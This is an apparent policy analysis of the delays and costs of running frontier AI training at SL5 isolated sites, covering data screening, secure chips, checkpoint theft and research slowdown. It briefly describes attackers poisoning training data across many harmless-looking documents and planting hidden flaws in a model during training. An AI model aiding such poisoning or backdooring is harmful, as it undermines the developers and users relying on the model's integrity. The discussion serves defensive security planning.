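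Code also has to move from the outer network into the enclave, even if the company wrote it itself, and this could be a problem during a long run. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware in the largest AI data centers fails daily and sometimes hourly, and one failed machine can stop a training run that has been going for weeks. Operators can handle most failures with recovery software they approved in advance. But an unexpected fault needs new code, which has to be written outside because the draft bans interactive programming inside the enclave. If a 90-day run had ten such faults and testing and signing each fix took an extra 12 hours, the run would lose five days.

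Data screening is harder to estimate. Suppose a company wants to import a billion documents and its software flags one in a thousand. One reviewer checking 200 a day would need 5,000 working days to check the million flagged documents. Fifty reviewers would need 100 working days, or about five months. If they checked a 2% sample instead, they would finish in two days. The sampling rule therefore affects the lag much more than the number of reviewers a company could realistically hire.

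A company could screen most of its text while the building was being built, leaving only newer material for later, but it might have to repeat the screening. The draft tells companies to record which version of the screening software checked each dataset, so that they can recheck the data when detection improves substantially.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available methods for detecting such material are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. Human review may also fail, because an attacker could spread the harmful pattern over thousands of documents that each look harmless. The company could therefore accept a delay of weeks and still import poisoned data. Excluding outside data altogether would be safer but would sacrifice a lot of training efficiency, because better data contributed more to efficiency than better methods did in Patel and Han's experiments.

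Reinforcement learning needs less imported text, because the model generates its own attempts at each task. However, an isolated model can't practice on the live internet. A company training an agent to use websites would have to build copies of them inside the isolated site and keep those copies up to date.

### Chips that don't yet meet the standard

The H100 servers Amazon announced in its Secret Region are the same kind it rents to ordinary customers. An SL5 site would need more than these servers, because the standard assumes that an attacker may already control the server around the accelerator or have access to the hardware.

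The accelerator would have to protect the model by itself. It would need to keep the server's main processor from reading its memory, encrypt what it sends to other accelerators, run only signed code, prove its identity to other chips and resist physical tampering. Nvidia's Blackwell chips do some of this. But Thiergart and colleagues write that Blackwell relies on the server's processor for memory isolation and code checks, and that commercial chipmakers don't try to defend against physical attacks.

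A software update can't close all these gaps. Chipmakers have to include the features before tapeout, when they send the finished design to the factory. Thiergart and colleagues warn that such features take years to develop and that customers have to ask for them early in the design process. If a chipmaker agreed to the requirements at the start of 2027 and needed three years to deliver, the first suitable chips would arrive in 2030, after the task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

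Buyers may also struggle to get what they ask for. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that AI hardware has few suppliers, which weakens their customers' bargaining position. A chipmaker with more orders than it can fill has little reason to change a design for one isolated site. It would have more reason if several of its largest customers wanted the same features, which is one advantage of a shared standard.

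A company that didn't want to wait could use current chips and accept weaker protection, though software might make up for some of the difference. On current chips, an attacker could combine several approved operations to leak data that none of them would leak alone. To address this, Thiergart and colleagues suggest running only larger, pre-checked blocks of operations. This would not require the chipmaker's help, but it would make the company's programs more complex and would not protect against physical tampering.

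Once suitable chips exist, using them might delay the site's models only slightly. If the chips were two years older than the best ordinary ones, the site would get about half the compute for the same money, and its models would be about three months behind. If the chips were current but their security features slowed them by 10%, the models would be about two weeks behind. The wait for the first suitable chip is a bigger problem, because the company can't train at SL5 until it arrives, whereas agencies in a classified cloud can keep working on older hardware.

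### Training inside or moving the model in later

A company can shorten the lag by doing less of the work in isolation. The safest choice is to train in isolation from the start, which protects the weights throughout the run and makes them harder to sabotage. It could also cause the longest delay, because the chips, code and data must all be inside before training begins.

Even then, some secrets could get out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that the methods behind AI progress are harder to protect than weights, because they exist in messages, documents and people's heads. A researcher could give away a valuable idea in a short conversation. Full protection would require limits on staff as well as computers, perhaps including travel restrictions and on-site housing. The report allows for a company to protect its weights more strictly than its methods, so a site could be well defended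 against the theft of a model and still leak much of what a competitor would need to build one.

The company could instead train on its ordinary clusters and move the finished model to the isolated site. This gives the most current model, because the training run can use the newest chips and all the available data, with no air gap. The move could also be quick. Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5 reached Amazon's Secret Region in under two months, and a company moving its own model to its own site would have fewer parties to consult.

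The weakness is that the model could be stolen before the move. During a long run, operators regularly save checkpoints so they can restart after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. If a company trained a model for 90 days and tested it for another 30, nearly finished copies would sit on less secure systems for more than a month. Isolating the model afterward can't recover a stolen copy or remove a hidden flaw that an attacker introduced during training.

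Later transfer works less well if the model is used mainly for AI research, as Thiergart and colleagues envision. Suppose an isolated model finds a better way to train its successor. The company would have to take that method out of the isolated network to use it on its ordinary cluster, where it would be easier to steal. To keep the method secret, the company would need to train the successor inside the isolated network.

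A compromise is to do the first stage of training outside and later stages in isolation. Some government agencies may soon do something similar. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that agencies will be able to take Nvidia's open models into isolated systems, train them on their own data and keep the resulting weights. Those agencies don't need to hide the original model, because anyone can download it. A frontier company's first-stage model would be valuable and could still be stolen from outside the isolated site, although the thief wouldn't get what the later stages added.

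The least disruptive option is to begin with inference. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025), Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's report on weights, suggested that the Defense or Energy Department fund small pilot sites that could run models but not pretrain them. Engineers would use the sites to test security equipment and train staff, and agencies could run sensitive work there. The sites could also serve as an "emergency" home for a model if someone discovered after training that it needed much stronger protection. A full-scale, government-owned site would come later and cost tens of billions of dollars.

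A pilot of this kind wouldn't slow training, and its models could be nearly as current as the company's own. But it would leave the training run and every copy of the model elsewhere exposed. If the company sold access to the same model from its ordinary data centers, the pilot would protect an agency's questions and the integrity of its copy, but not the secrecy of the weights. In an emergency, the company would have to shut down its commercial service and delete the outside copies before the isolated copy offered much protection.

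### How much isolation slows research

The lags given so far are based on the assumption that people at an isolated site work as fast as their competitors. Many experts doubt this. When RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 report, the most controversial measures for Levels 4 and 5 were those likely to reduce productivity and collaboration. Some thought that limiting the data leaving a system was very useful and wouldn't cause much inconvenience, while others thought it would be ineffective and would severely harm legitimate work.

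Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split two years later. The two sides mostly agreed that strict security was expensive and necessary against the strongest attackers, but disagreed about whether it was worth it for a particular company. Separating research teams was a special concern because AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

Even Thiergart, a leading supporter of SL5, accepts much of this criticism. She said in 2025 that the strict separation of information common in government programs would have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also thought government clearances were too slow and that top engineers would refuse to move to a data center in the desert. The 2026 draft responds to some of these objections by allowing offices in cities, private vetting and quick experiments outside the enclaves. It does not yet show that researchers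 would be nearly as productive under those rules.

Slower research would be more serious than a fixed delay, because the gap would keep growing. A site that receives every improvement 30 days late stays 30 days behind. If isolation makes a company's researchers 20% slower than their competitors, the company will be 2.4 months behind after one year and 4.8 months behind after two, unless it can import enough of what others discover.

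By Raschka's measure, the best downloadable model is about three months behind the best public one. If that gap stayed the same, a company that started at the frontier and worked 20% more slowly would fall behind the best downloadable model after about 15 months, and its weights would then hardly be worth stealing. With a 10% slowdown, it would fall behind after about two and a half years.

These figures are pessimistic in one respect, because they assume that competitors don't isolate their own work. If all the leading companies adopted similar rules at once, none would fall behind the others. Nevo argues that competition discourages any one company from acting alone, and that companies would suffer only part of the harm from a theft. Those are good reasons for common rules, but the rules wouldn't keep companies from falling behind a foreign competitor that ignores them.

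Isolation might also hold a company back less if AI models did most of its research, because their work wouldn't depend on travel, conferences or being near San Francisco. The isolated network would need plenty of computing power to run the models and their experiments.

### Whether the option could be ready in time

In 2024, RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Some of the experts it consulted thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable attackers, while others thought Level 3 measures would be enough. According to MATS, a research training program, the SL5 team has since been working with frontier companies on prototypes of mock SL5 data centers. No company appears to have announced a working SL5 training site.

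The SL5 Task Force wants companies to have, by 2028 or 2029, the option to isolate their training within six months of deciding to. It doesn't ask them to isolate it now. Nevo also favors preparing first and deciding later, and argues that developing the tools doesn't in itself slow AI progress. That argument is convincing for security research and small pilots, but less so for chip features and secure buildings, which use engineers, money and construction capacity that could have gone into ordinary data centers.

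Six months is feasible only if the slow work is already finished. The company would need vetted staff, a suitable building with power, and chips that met the standard. Keeping those chips idle would be expensive. If the company used them for ordinary work in the meantime, it would have to make sure before the switch that nobody had tampered with them. It could also leave the building empty and order chips after the decision, but six months might not be long enough to get and inspect them.

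The company would probably keep training elsewhere during the switch, since a six-month pause would put it six months behind. Its newest model would then remain exposed for those months, even though the company had already decided that the model needed the strongest protection.

The schedule may already be too slow for the task force's own purpose. OpenAI expects to have automated AI researchers by 2028, and the draft describes a company close to automating AI research as a primary user of SL5. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a page from the Institute for Security and Technology, which hosts the project, says that on the current path AI research will likely be automated before any company reaches SL5. A site that opened in 2029 with the newest chips would have almost no hardware lag, but the company would already have done its first automated research on less secure systems.
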